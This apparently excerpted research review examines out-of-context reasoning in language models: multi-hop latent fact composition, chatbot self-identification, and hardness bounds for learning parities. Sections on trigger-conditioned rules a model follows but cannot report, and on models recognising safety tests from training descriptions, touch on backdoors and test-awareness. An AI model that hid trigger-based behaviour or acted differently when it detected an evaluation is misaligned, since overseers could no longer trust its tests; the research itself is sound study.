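The practice had already taught the model how to handle a program in which one code name's output goes into another, so at test time it only had to do the same with different functions. GPT-3.5 apparently could not compose two functions at the first request after learning each from plain examples alone, which is what spontaneous combination would require. Evidence scattered through ordinary text would rarely come with thousands of worked examples of how to combine it.

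The practice carried over to functions that had never appeared in a combination, but the gain on composition is so small that a shortcut could explain it. The test left out the two functions that return true or false, leaving nine. If it paired these at random, a model that correctly applied only one function in each pair would still be right at least one time in nine, or about 11%, because one of the nine returns its input unchanged.

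Addition and subtraction leave less room for this shortcut, so the 20% gain is better evidence that the model can combine latents. They also let the model compute both functions at the same time, because a prompt such as f(22) − g(98) contains both inputs. For f(g(5)), the model must compute g(5) before it can start on f.

GPT-3.5 composed functions better when its prompt contained examples of them than when it had learned them through fine-tuning, although it scored worse with prompting on the Functions tests overall. The prompts contained no examples of functions being combined. The two conditions used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the result suggests that the model could compose functions to some extent and had more trouble when it had to retrieve them from its weights.

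### Facts from separate documents

Composing functions also requires arithmetic, which a model can get wrong for unrelated reasons. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by using facts that a model only has to recall. They invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts. Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings, and the two facts in a pair never appeared in the same document. They then asked the models questions that required both facts, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in. Because the training data stated each fact outright, the models only had to combine the facts, not infer them from indirect evidence.

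For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-step question, both with a written-out answer and with an immediate one. The test used the other 243. The models recalled the single facts and could usually answer the two-step question if they wrote the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Accuracy alone might have hidden partial success, since a model could raise the probability of Showing without making it the top answer. For the two open models, the researchers therefore compared the loss on the correct cities with the loss on randomly shuffled ones. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so practice on 450 pairs did not measurably raise the probability of the correct answers for the remaining pairs.

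Models succeeded under other conditions. Llama scored above zero when the two facts of a pair appeared in the same training document, and also without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts along with those of ten other pairs. The same-document result may not involve two steps, because a model that reads about Russ and Showing together can link them directly.

The strongest evidence of real combination comes from pairs of one new and one old fact. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on links between invented people and real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about the real thing, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. No document connects Nadia with Scala's creator, so the model could not have memorised the answer. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of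 the old ones, and answered roughly 20% of the two-step questions. If it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have answered about

0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 64%

so it achieved about a third of what its knowledge allowed.

The question about food in City 50337 has the same structure, a new link followed by old knowledge. GPT-3.5 gave the correct food an average probability of 57% when the other options came from neighbouring countries. Because this is a multiple-choice score, it is not comparable with Llama's 20%.

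### How the second lookup goes wrong

A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and each layer passes its results only to later ones. To name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without written reasoning, the model has to identify the spouse, Hay, in one layer and use that to retrieve her birthplace, Showing, in a later one. If it stores Hay's birthplace around layer 10 but doesn't identify Hay until layer 20, it is too late to retrieve the birthplace. Written reasoning avoids this problem because once the model has written "Hay", it processes the name from the first layer. Balesni and colleagues cite Biran and colleagues (2024), who found that models often identify the middle term of a real-world question but then fail to use it in later layers.

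But timing cannot be the whole explanation. If facts ended up in random layers, the marriage would be in an earlier layer than the birthplace about half the time, and the models should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training only layers 0–12 of Llama on the marriages and only layers 12–24 on the birthplaces. The loss improved slightly but stayed close to chance. They also added a training signal that pushed layer 10 to represent the spouse. The model learned to do this for the questions it trained on, but not for new ones.

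The researchers suspect that the model represents Hay one way when she is the answer to a question and another way when she is the subject. Training on "Who is Russ married to?" teaches the model to produce an activation that makes "Hay" the likely next word. Training on Hay's birthplace teaches it to recall the birthplace from the word "Hay" in the prompt. The activation that produces "Hay" as an answer may therefore be useless for recalling where she was born.

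In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a problem of this kind in small eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on symbolic facts. Every fact appeared alone in the training data, but only some also appeared in two-step questions. Whether the models could answer a new two-step question depended on which of its facts had appeared in such questions before.

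| First fact seen in two-step questions? | Second fact seen in two-step questions? | Does the model answer new questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, eventually with perfect accuracy |
| No | Yes | Increasingly, later in training |
| Yes | No | No, near chance throughout |
| No | No | No, near chance throughout |

The lower layers correctly found the middle term of a two-step question, but the model failed after that step. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only learn to turn it into output. A single matrix could reproduce almost everything the upper layers did for these questions. A two-step question also requires the upper layers to look up the second fact, which they have never had to do for a fact that appeared only on its own.

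Zhang and colleagues found two remedies that greatly improved performance on the questions that had failed. One was to train the upper layers directly on the missing facts, presented as internal activations instead of words. The other was a looped design that passes the network's result through the same layers again, so the layers that looked up the first fact can also look up the second.

This may explain why forcing the storage order did not help Llama. That training put the birthplaces in the upper layers, but always with the word "Hay" in the prompt. The upper layers therefore learned to use the lower layers' representation of a written name, which may differ from the one the lower layers produce when they retrieve the name themselves. Zhang and colleagues' training removed this difference. Their account also fits the success with Scala, because pretraining text probably uses facts about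 Scala in many combinations, while Hay's birthplace appeared in Llama's training data only as an isolated fact.

A study that used sentences instead of symbols supports the same conclusion. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled at least 97% of single facts but correctly answered only about 1% of questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. Increasing the model's size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference. The researchers then added sentences that combined facts about some of the people. With the best mix of these sentences, the model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about people from that group who had not appeared in fine-tuning, but still only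 about 1% of those about everyone else.

Karmim and colleagues think the added sentences taught associations specific to those people instead of a general skill. This reading is supported by the accuracy on three-step questions, which stayed at about 1–2% even for people in the favoured group. In their data, people outside the group had friends and enemies only outside it, so every question about them chained two isolated facts. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the first or the second fact was the problem.

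Larger models show a similar gap between knowing facts and combining them. *Composition Collapse* (2026) counts only failures in which a model stably knows every fact a question needs, and finds that writing out its reasoning makes these failures three to five times less common. It also finds that two post-training methods can differ by less than two percentage points in how stably the model knows single facts, but by over 40 points in how often it fails to combine them.

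### Chains of facts from pretraining

When all the facts come from pretraining, recent models can manage more than two steps. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, and always giving the most common answer would have scored under 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step and 3.9% of three-step questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off the model's reasoning mode and had to suppress the reasoning indirectly, marking any answer with visible reasoning as wrong.

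No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. If Gemini 3 Pro's score had fallen by the same proportion with each added step, it would have gone from 60% to 34% to about 19%. The actual drop was sharper, which suggests that something besides the chance of error at each step limits performance on long chains.

The number of layers alone does not set that limit. Gemini scored 46% and 18% when it answered straight after the question, and 60% and 34% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, without adding layers for sequential steps. The extra parallel computation may let the model find an early fact sooner or more reliably, leaving enough layers to find the next.

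Combining facts is also harder when a model has to recall them from its weights. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the tables and the question several times. It then answered every two-step and three-step question correctly and over 75% of the four-step ones. Working from memory, it did worse than Opus 4, which got 31% of two-step questions right. With the tables, the model has to do little more than match strings, though it must make the matches in sequence. Models were also better at adding several remembered numbers than at chaining the same number of lookups, just as GPT-3.5 was better at adding hidden functions than at composing them.

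OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra goes further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, several of which are longer versions of others. The shortest version of one question asks for the element whose atomic number is the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it, and each row below adds one step.

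| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

With 20 to 50 attempts per question, the difference between 70% and 62% could be chance. The drop to 20% is too large to be chance, although Einstein's birthplace is well known. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar jump on a wider range of tasks.

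Astra's design may be part of the reason. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI used a looped structure for part of the model. Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers, which is also how it helped the small transformers. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence. Comparing Astra with Sol cannot show whether looping caused the improvement, because the two models probably differ in many other ways. Subramani's questions also use only facts from pretraining, so they don't test whether a looped model could combine two facts from separate fine-tuning documents.

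### Rules that apply only under a condition

A rule such as "take risks only if a certain phrase is present" also combines a behaviour with a condition. Gemma learned to follow such a rule almost perfectly but could not report it. It handled new examples, so Wang and colleagues conclude that it had not merely memorised the training ones. They conclude that it could not report the rule because it failed to generalise from the behaviour to a description of it.

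The number of steps is unlikely to be the explanation here, because Gemma had no difficulty applying the condition. A better explanation may be that the training task only requires Gemma to react to the trigger when it appears. To describe the rule, Gemma has to represent the connection between trigger and behaviour even when the prompt contains no trigger. Other models have sometimes described such rules, but not reliably.

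### Matching behaviour to an earlier description

Abduction means inferring the best explanation of an observation. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether models can do this using facts that appear only in their training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of their answers. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then put sample answers in the prompt, as if the model had written them itself, and asked the model for its name.

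GPT-4o succeeded with Pangolin. After one or more German answers, it gave that name at least 84% of the time. But it had already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any answers, so the evidence multiplied the odds by a factor of at least

(0.84 / 0.16) / (0.49 / 0.51) ≈ 5.5

Only one of the three chatbots answers in German, so a careful reader of the descriptions could have identified it from a single German answer. GPT-4o did not reliably identify Albatross, and it named Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's answers than before. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three chatbots.

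The names Albatross and Axolotl take more tokens to write than Pangolin, but Imran and colleagues note that this would not explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behaviour more accurately than the others'. The behaviours themselves may differ in difficulty, since speaking German is familiar and obvious from any sentence, while a preference for initial vowels is unusual and easy to miss.

In another experiment, the prompt contained neither the descriptions nor the sample answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers in which a growing share of the words began with a vowel. A copy that had already learned the descriptions reached a share of 50% after four rounds, while one that had not needed all seven. From the third round on, the first copy also called itself Axolotl more often than either of the other names, so it had connected behaviour learned in one training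 run with a description learned in another. By the sixth round, however, it used the name less often than before the first, perhaps because it was forgetting the descriptions.

GPT-4o might do this in two steps, first recognising the behaviour and then looking up whose behaviour it is. Or training on the descriptions may have given the name and the behaviour such similar internal representations that anything that evokes one also evokes the other. Imran and colleagues suggest questions that could distinguish these explanations, such as which chatbot would *not* have written the answers, or whether the model's name is that of an amphibian. Simple association would not be enough to answer either question.

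### The latent or the number of steps?

Accuracy on two-step questions ranges from chance to perfect, so having two steps doesn't by itself make a question too hard. The models that failed on questions about invented spouses could recall the individual facts, so poor learning of those facts doesn't explain the failures. Models fail most consistently when they have learned the second fact only in isolation and have to reach it from a result they worked out internally. Even with well-known facts, accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, and how many steps a model can handle varies with the model and its design.

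Computational hardness probably does not cause the two-step failures, since small looped transformers learned to answer such questions. The strict version of the missing-concept explanation fits better, because pretraining provides a ready-made concept of Scala but not of Hay. Training conditions also matter, since the same small model succeeded once its upper layers had been trained on the right kind of input.

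Most of this evidence comes from facts stated outright in the training data. Function composition does chain two inferred latents, but it also tests arithmetic. The Locations task could be a cleaner test. Researchers could train a model on the distances between City 50337 and other cities and, in separate documents, on the statement that Nadia lives in City 50337. They could then ask which country Nadia lives in. The question does not include the code name, so the model would have to retrieve it internally before using what it had inferred about the city. If Zhang and colleagues' account applies to large models, the model should fail even when it can correctly say which country City 50337 is in.

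Training a second model on the statement that Nadia lives in Paris would show whether the inferred latent causes the failure. The second model's question would need one more step to keep the number of steps equal, such as asking what the national anthem of Nadia's country is called. If only the second model succeeded, the obstacle would be the newly inferred latent. If both failed, the chain might be too long.

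## Which latents are hard for any learner trained by gradient descent?

Parity is the usual example of a problem that gradient descent might not be able to solve at all. The learner has to infer hidden 0/1 values from examples that reveal only whether the sum of some of them is odd or even. A guess that gets nearly all the values right can do no better than chance. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) traces the difficulty to Minsky and Papert's book on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, and counts it among the causes of the scepticism about neural networks in the 1970s.

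### Elimination solves parity quickly

Suppose X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, X1 + X2 is odd and X2 + X3 is even. Adding X3 to X1 + X2 leaves the sum odd, so X3 is 0. Then X2 is 0 too, and X1 is 1.

This method, Gaussian elimination, needs very little data. Fifty random sums of 40 variables determine all the values in all but about one case in a thousand. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) notes that the number of computing steps grows with the cube of the number of variables. For 40 variables, that is some tens of thousands of steps.

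Elimination works because it combines particular examples exactly. Gradient descent computes a small correction from each example separately and applies the average, so it can learn only what shows up in those averages.

### What an average reveals

Suppose that each example includes each variable independently with probability ½, and that two assignments of values differ on X1. Each sum without X1 can be paired with the same sum plus X1. Adding X1 changes the parity under the assignment where X1 is 1 but not under the other, so the two assignments agree on exactly one sum in each pair, and therefore on exactly half of all sums. If one assignment is correct, the other predicts 50% of the examples correctly, whether it has 39 of the 40 values right or only 20.

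Kim and Suzuki cite a theorem that turns this into a limit on gradients. Let N be the number of candidate assignments, and let F bound the typical size of the model's own gradients. If the truth is equally likely to be any candidate, the gradient varies with the truth by only

Var ≤ F² / N

The informative part of the gradient therefore has a typical size of at most F/√N. This limit is F/16 with eight variables, where N is 256, and about a millionth of F with 40 variables. An average over 32,000 examples has a random error of roughly F/180, so a signal of F/16 would be easy to detect, but detecting a signal of a millionth of F would take about a trillion examples.

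The best-known bound of this kind concerns statistical queries. The learner may ask for the average of any quantity over the examples, and it receives an answer that is accurate to within a tolerance τ. To predict parities of n variables better than chance, according to Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, it must make at least

(2ⁿτ² − 1) / 2

queries. The table uses a tolerance of 0.01, about the error of an average over 10,000 examples.

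| Variables | Candidate assignments | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | None |
| 20 | 1 million | 52 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 55 million |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 920 trillion |

Each component of a gradient is one such average, so a model with a billion trainable weights makes a billion queries per training step. For that model, the bound rules out nothing at 40 variables but requires at least 920,000 steps at 64. Each extra variable doubles the minimum number of steps, so having a thousand times as many weights offsets only about ten more variables.

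For a given number of variables, a latent is also easier to learn when few of them are 1. A learner that knows exactly three of 40 variables are 1 has 9,880 candidates, compared with 138 billion if it knows that exactly 20 are. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) finds that ordinary gradient descent learns parities with few 1s nearly as efficiently as the statistical-query limit allows, which is little better than trying every candidate.

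### Loopholes in the bound

In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) try to fix two weaknesses of the statistical-query bound. The bound allows worst-case errors in the answers, while the noise in real gradients is random. It also shows only that every method fails on some parity, not whether a particular parity, such as the sum of all the variables, is hard.

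Shoshani and Shamir prove that if a fixed parity involves enough variables, a network with one hidden layer will not learn it in any reasonable number of steps when trained from ordinary random starting weights by gradient descent with random noise. The network could represent the parity with one more hidden unit than there are variables, but training does not find that solution. The proof's constants are loose, so for a run of 1,000 steps it guarantees nothing about parities of fewer than about 125 variables.

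The starting weights matter too. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary networks can efficiently learn the parity of all their inputs if every starting weight is +1 or −1, and that adding enough random noise to those weights prevents this. Neither result covers the pretrained weights that fine-tuning starts from.

*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves that gradient descent can imitate any method of learning from examples, including elimination, if the computer calculates gradients precisely enough for the batch size. For batches of 64, the rounding error has to be below 1/512. The imitation requires a network built for the purpose, so noiseless parity is hard for ordinary networks trained by gradient descent, but not for every possible network.

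### Eight variables are too few

In the Parity Learning task of *Connecting the Dots*, four of the eight binary variables were equal to 1. Each fine-tuning run of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 made one pass over 32,000 sums, in batches of 64. Even if every sum had included each variable with probability ½, the 256 possible assignments would have been too few for the statistical-query bound to matter.

The actual sums were easier still. The researchers drew the four to six terms of each sum with replacement, so a variable could appear more than once. Two copies of a variable always add up to an even number and cancel. One of the published examples is

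ZAQMU + HKDHS + NMHML + NMHML + NMHML + ZAQMU

Both copies of ZAQMU cancel, as do two of the three copies of NMHML. This leaves HKDHS + NMHML, which shows only whether those two variables are equal.

Some five-term sums reduce to a single variable and so give away its value. For a particular variable X, this happens in four ways:

- X once and two other variables twice each: 630 orderings
- X three times and another variable twice: 70 orderings
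- X once and another variable four times: 35 orderings
- X five times: 1 ordering

That makes 736 orderings for each of the eight variables, out of 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sums:

8 × 736 / 32,768 ≈ 18%

A third of the examples have five terms, so about 6% of all examples, or some 1,900, reveal one value. This gives about 240 examples for each variable. The rest of the training set can be counted the same way.

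| Variables left after cancelling | Share of examples | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 700 |
| 1 | 6% | 1,900 |
| 2 | 31% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 21% | 6,600 |
| 4 | 31% | 9,800 |
| 5 or 6 | 9% | 3,000 |

Short sums also restore partial credit for nearly correct assignments. An assignment that is wrong about one variable fails only when that variable appears an odd number of times, which happens in 34% of four-term sums, 38% of five-term sums and 41% of six-term sums. It therefore predicts about 62% of the examples correctly. If the sums included each variable with probability ½, it would predict only 50%. Gradient descent can use this difference to move towards the right answer.

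Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) study the same effect in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*. Ordinary networks learn parities efficiently from inputs that involve few variables. When such inputs are very rare, the other inputs in random batches outweigh them, and a network learns faster if it trains on the rare ones first. In *Connecting the Dots*, more than a third of the examples involve at most two variables after cancelling, so such examples are common enough to help in any order.

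GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, where guessing would give 50%. It could also use the values in other ways, such as dividing a variable by 3 or printing one of two words depending on its value. GPT-3.5 did infer unstated values, because it had to work out from the outputs how each sum constrained the variables, but this is weak evidence that a language model can learn hard parities. The direct test was also close to the training task, since one version asked the model to print a variable, which amounts to a sum with one term.

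The Llama 3 runs are weaker evidence still. Both sizes of the model beat the baseline, but each run used 384,000 examples, 12 times as many as the GPT runs. About 23,000 of the 384,000 reduced to a single variable. The task contains only 247 different sums after cancelling, so each sum appeared more than 1,500 times per run on average, and a model could have memorised them all.

A real test of hardness would use 64 or more variables and include each one in a sum with probability ½. It would need a control, because adding 30 numbers without writing out intermediate steps is difficult even when the numbers are known. The researchers could train one copy of the model to compute the sums with the values given, and another on the sums alone. If only the second copy failed, the difficulty would be in finding the latent. If adding sums of one or two variables to its training data then let it succeed,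 the cause would be the lack of partial credit.

This explanation isn't necessary for any of the failures on the other four tasks, because each of those latents had few candidates or allowed partial credit for a nearly correct guess. The same is probably true of most facts that a developer would filter from training data. Passwords and encryption keys are much more like a parity, because a nearly correct password or key is useless.

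### Associations that come too easily

Gradient descent finds other latents from very little evidence. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on invented people, stating the city where each person lived and, for a fifth of them, the language they spoke. The models then had to predict the language of everyone else. Four people per city whose language was stated were enough for the models to learn the link between city and language.

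The researchers also tested invented links, such as between a sport and a kind of music, or between a city and the wrong language. They ranked ten answers by the probability the model gave each, counting from 0 for the most probable. With real pairs of city and language, the correct answer had an average rank of at most 0.13 for all five models. With the invented links, the averages ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. A model that ranked the languages first, but in random order, would average 2, and 17 of the 20 averages were lower. So the models usually learned the invented links too, though less well, and Qwen-2-7B failed on two of the four.

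Huang and colleagues explain this with a proof about a one-layer transformer. One of its matrices is the product of two smaller matrices that are trained separately. Gradient descent on these two favours a product with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which tends to make its rank low. Training the whole matrix directly favours a small Frobenius norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

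A table with two people shows why this matters. Ann lives in Paris and speaks French, and Raul lives in Paris.

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The squared norms of this matrix are

Frobenius: 3 + x²  and  nuclear: 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|

The Frobenius norm is smallest at x = 0, which leaves Raul's language blank. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1, which fills in French. In the full model, training makes the correct answer beat every wrong one by a margin of at least 1 for people whose language it has seen. For the others, the margin is at least

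min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train and m_test are the numbers of people per city whose language is in the training data and missing from it. With four and 16, this is ½. The margin is positive even if only one person per city has a known language, and it doesn't depend on whether the link makes sense.

The proof covers a single layer with simplified attention, and it assumes that attention is fixed in the two-piece version. But a LoRA adapter is also a product of two matrices that training adjusts separately, so a similar bias may affect many fine-tuning runs.

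Learning that Parisians speak French is close to the opposite of learning a parity. Every French-speaking Parisian pushes the weights in the same direction, so averaging strengthens the link, while the examples of a parity mostly cancel each other out. But because such links are easy to learn, a model might also infer false rules from coincidences in a small dataset. If four Parisians each have 100 unrelated attributes with five equally likely values, there is a 55% chance that all four have the same value for at least one attribute. Tests of OOCR could measure this by including questions about latents that the training data do not contain.

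### Learning parity with written steps

Parity becomes easy to learn when the training data include the intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki trained a one-layer transformer on the parity of a hidden set of up to 32 bits out of 64. They broke the calculation into a tree of steps, each combining two input bits or earlier results, and trained the model on the correct answer to each step. For a step at the lowest level, the model has only about 2,000 possible pairs of bits to choose from.

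They prove that a single gradient update is enough if the model is given the correct earlier results during training. In their experiments, a model trained only on final answers never did better than guessing. A model that had to build on its own intermediate results also failed, because early mistakes ruined the later steps, but it succeeded once the researchers added checks that blocked later steps until the earlier ones worked.

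In a test of OOCR, such steps would state the latent in the training data. A worked solution of X2 + X3 + X1, for example, would start with the value of X2. These results therefore show how to teach a parity, but not whether a model can infer one that its training data never states.

Worked solutions may be rare in training data. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, training transformers from scratch to compute the parity of all 50 bits of an input. Some training examples listed the running parity after every bit, and the rest gave only the final answer. The models quickly learned to write out the running parity, but never learned to give the answer directly, even after more than ten million examples. With 11 or 12 bits, models did eventually learn to answer directly.

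When a model always chose its most probable next token, its accuracy was at chance for p below about a third and perfect well above it. A short calculation explains the threshold. A long answer begins with the first bit, and a short answer, being a guess, matches that bit half the time. Once the model has written a token that matches, the probability that it is writing a long answer is

p / [p + (1 − p)/2] = 2p / (1 + p)

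This is more than ½ only if p is more than ⅓. Below that, the model most often stops after one token.

Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers then quickly raised accuracy to 100%. Long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time, so training only on correct answers changes the share of long ones from p to 2p/(1 + p). A share of 25% becomes 40% after one round, which is past the threshold. Reinforcement learning thus made the models use a method they had already learned from worked examples. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it taught them to compute the parity of 50 bits in one step.

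### Rules missing from the training data

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested whether a model can infer part of a parity rule that its training never shows. The model predicts a row of 0/1 cells that changes in steps. Each cell's new value is the parity of its current value and its two neighbours' values, so there are eight possible input patterns. Gray removed one pattern from the training signal wherever it occurred. The model trained on four steps at a time, and a wrong guess about the removed pattern still led to errors in other cells one step later.

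Similarity to known patterns doesn't help, because changing any one bit of the missing pattern reverses the answer. Gray proves that several standard similarity-based methods must get the answer wrong. The two-layer transformer recovered the missing entry in only 8 of 80 runs after 50 passes through the data. Longer runs succeeded in 47 of 60 cases on patterns that had failed at first. Models that predicted a single step of a related rule did no better than always giving the most common answer.

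This is good evidence that gradient descent can infer an unstated value from its consequences. But the latent had only two possible values, so this result does not conflict with bounds that depend on there being very many. Gray also let gradients flow through the model's own predictions from step to step, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do.

A second experiment used ordinary training. The model saw the results of calculations that chained two operations, such as XOR and OR, and had to infer and name the operations that produced them. The training data included 48 of the 49 possible pairs. On four held-out pairs, the model was right 28–73% of the time when the training answers included intermediate results, and 6–33% when they did not. It had seen every operation in other pairs, so it was recombining familiar operations.

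### Which bounds survive a change of model, data or method

Pretraining cannot help a model guess random values, so the bounds for random parities also apply to large pretrained models, except the purpose-built networks that imitate elimination. The bounds are much more sensitive to the data. In *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, Takhanov (2025) proves a bound on how much the gradient depends on the hidden function, for almost any model and loss. This bound weakens when the inputs come from a narrower range, so training on different examples of the same latent can make the gradient informative.

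Takhanov's main example is learning with errors, a problem that is related to parity and underlies recent encryption standards. Each training example gives the remainder when a weighted sum of hidden whole numbers is divided by some number q, with a small random error added. For parameters in real use, the bound on the gradient's variance is around 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. The bound is far higher when the weights are small, which is consistent with recent attacks that first convert the examples into ones with small weights.

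Errors in the data make parity hard for elimination too. With 40 variables and 10% of the answers wrong, a set of 40 equations is entirely correct about 1.5% of the time, so a computer that keeps trying new sets can expect to succeed after about 70 attempts. With 400 variables, it would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ attempts. Much better methods exist, but Reyzin reports that researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm exists. If they are right, a model couldn't solve the problem efficiently by working through it in writing either.

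| Latent | A larger or pretrained model | Different training examples | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parity, no errors | Still hard for ordinary networks | Easy with enough short sums | Easy if the training data show the steps |
| One fixed parity | Proved hard only for one hidden layer | Proved hard only for uniform inputs | Outside the proof |
| Parity with errors, or learning with errors | Believed hard | Weaker protection if inputs are restricted | Believed hard |

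A model could get around the bounds for error-free parity even without worked solutions in its training data. The bounds limit what a trained network can predict directly, but a network can also memorise individual examples. A model that could recite 50 of its training sums could write them down and solve for 40 variables by elimination. None of the parity experiments tests this, and the rules of OOCR exclude it because the model has to answer without written reasoning. A developer who relies on filtering, however, can't assume that the model will answer that way.

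## Do stronger base models fail less?

If models fail to infer latents mainly because they are too weak, a better base model trained on the same data should infer more of them. In *Connecting the Dots*, the researchers checked this on every task except Functions by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same data with the same settings. GPT-4's average score on questions about the latents was higher on all four tasks. (One sentence in an appendix puts GPT-3.5 ahead, but this looks like a slip, since the main text and the plots all favour GPT-4.)

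### Where GPT-4 gained

On Coins, Mixture of Functions and Parity Learning, GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at the training task, so it must have made better use of what it learned or learned it in a form that was easier to use. Training scores cannot separate these possibilities, since Qwen3-32B adapters with equally good training scores differed in what they let the model report. GPT-3.5's training scores on Mixture of Functions were also nearly perfect, which left GPT-4 almost no room to do better.

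On Locations, GPT-4 did improve at the training task. Its typical error on distances to unseen cities was about 180 km, against about 280 km for GPT-3.5. This could explain much of its advantage on the other questions. Suppose, as before, that the errors come from a blurred idea of where the city is, and that GPT-3.5's estimate has a standard deviation of 200 km on each axis. The evidence then favours the true city over a rival 350 km away by a factor of 4.6. If GPT-4's blur is smaller in proportion to its distance errors, its standard deviation is about 129 km, and the factor becomes

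exp(350² / (2 × 129²)) ≈ 40

On these assumptions, GPT-4 would answer Istanbul instead of Ankara, as GPT-3.5 did, only if it initially assigned Istanbul about 40 times the probability of Ankara. A moderate improvement in training can therefore remove a failure that looks like a fixed bias.

GPT-4 avoided only some of the failures. It could tell biased coins from fair ones, but it still favored 0.8 as the bias in every run and seldom named the right pair of functions.

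### How far to trust the comparison

Differences in architecture or fine-tuning method could still explain GPT-4's gain. The training settings are probably not the cause, because the researchers chose them using only GPT-3.5, which, if anything, would have favored GPT-3.5.

"Connecting the Dots" ran GPT-4 fewer times than GPT-3.5 to save money, for example five times instead of ten on Locations. It did not run GPT-4 on Functions at all. This gap is unfortunate because Functions has the widest range of latents, and the affine functions that GPT-3.5 struggled to define would have been a good test of whether a stronger model can infer more complex latents.

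Comparing models of different sizes from one family avoids some of these problems, but the results are mixed. On Parity Learning, Llama 3 8B did better than Llama 3 70B when asked directly for the variables' values. In Karmim and colleagues' tests, larger models were no better than smaller ones at two-step questions. The largest Qwen3 model was the best at reporting characters' preferences, but the 14B model failed partly because of its training settings.

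### Size helped only after the data changed

An earlier experiment shows how the training data can hide the benefit of a larger model. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) wanted to forecast when models could recognise a safety test from descriptions of it in their training data. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German, then asked them to respond as those chatbots would. Asked for Pangolin's reply to a question about the weather, a model had to answer in German, although the prompt did not mention German. A harder version of the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts.

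The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, failed when the researchers fine-tuned it on a single wording of each description. They then had each description reworded in 300 ways and varied the share of reworded documents while keeping the dataset size fixed. With no rewording, accuracy was about 0%. When a tenth of the documents were reworded, accuracy was clearly above the 2% that the model scored without fine-tuning. Adding worked examples from other chatbots improved accuracy further, but the model could succeed without them.

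When the fine-tuning data included paraphrases, accuracy rose with model size in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families, on both easier and harder prompts. Without paraphrases, even the largest GPT-3 model scored about zero, so comparing model sizes would probably have shown no benefit from scale. If a larger model fails as badly as a smaller one, the data may be limiting both.

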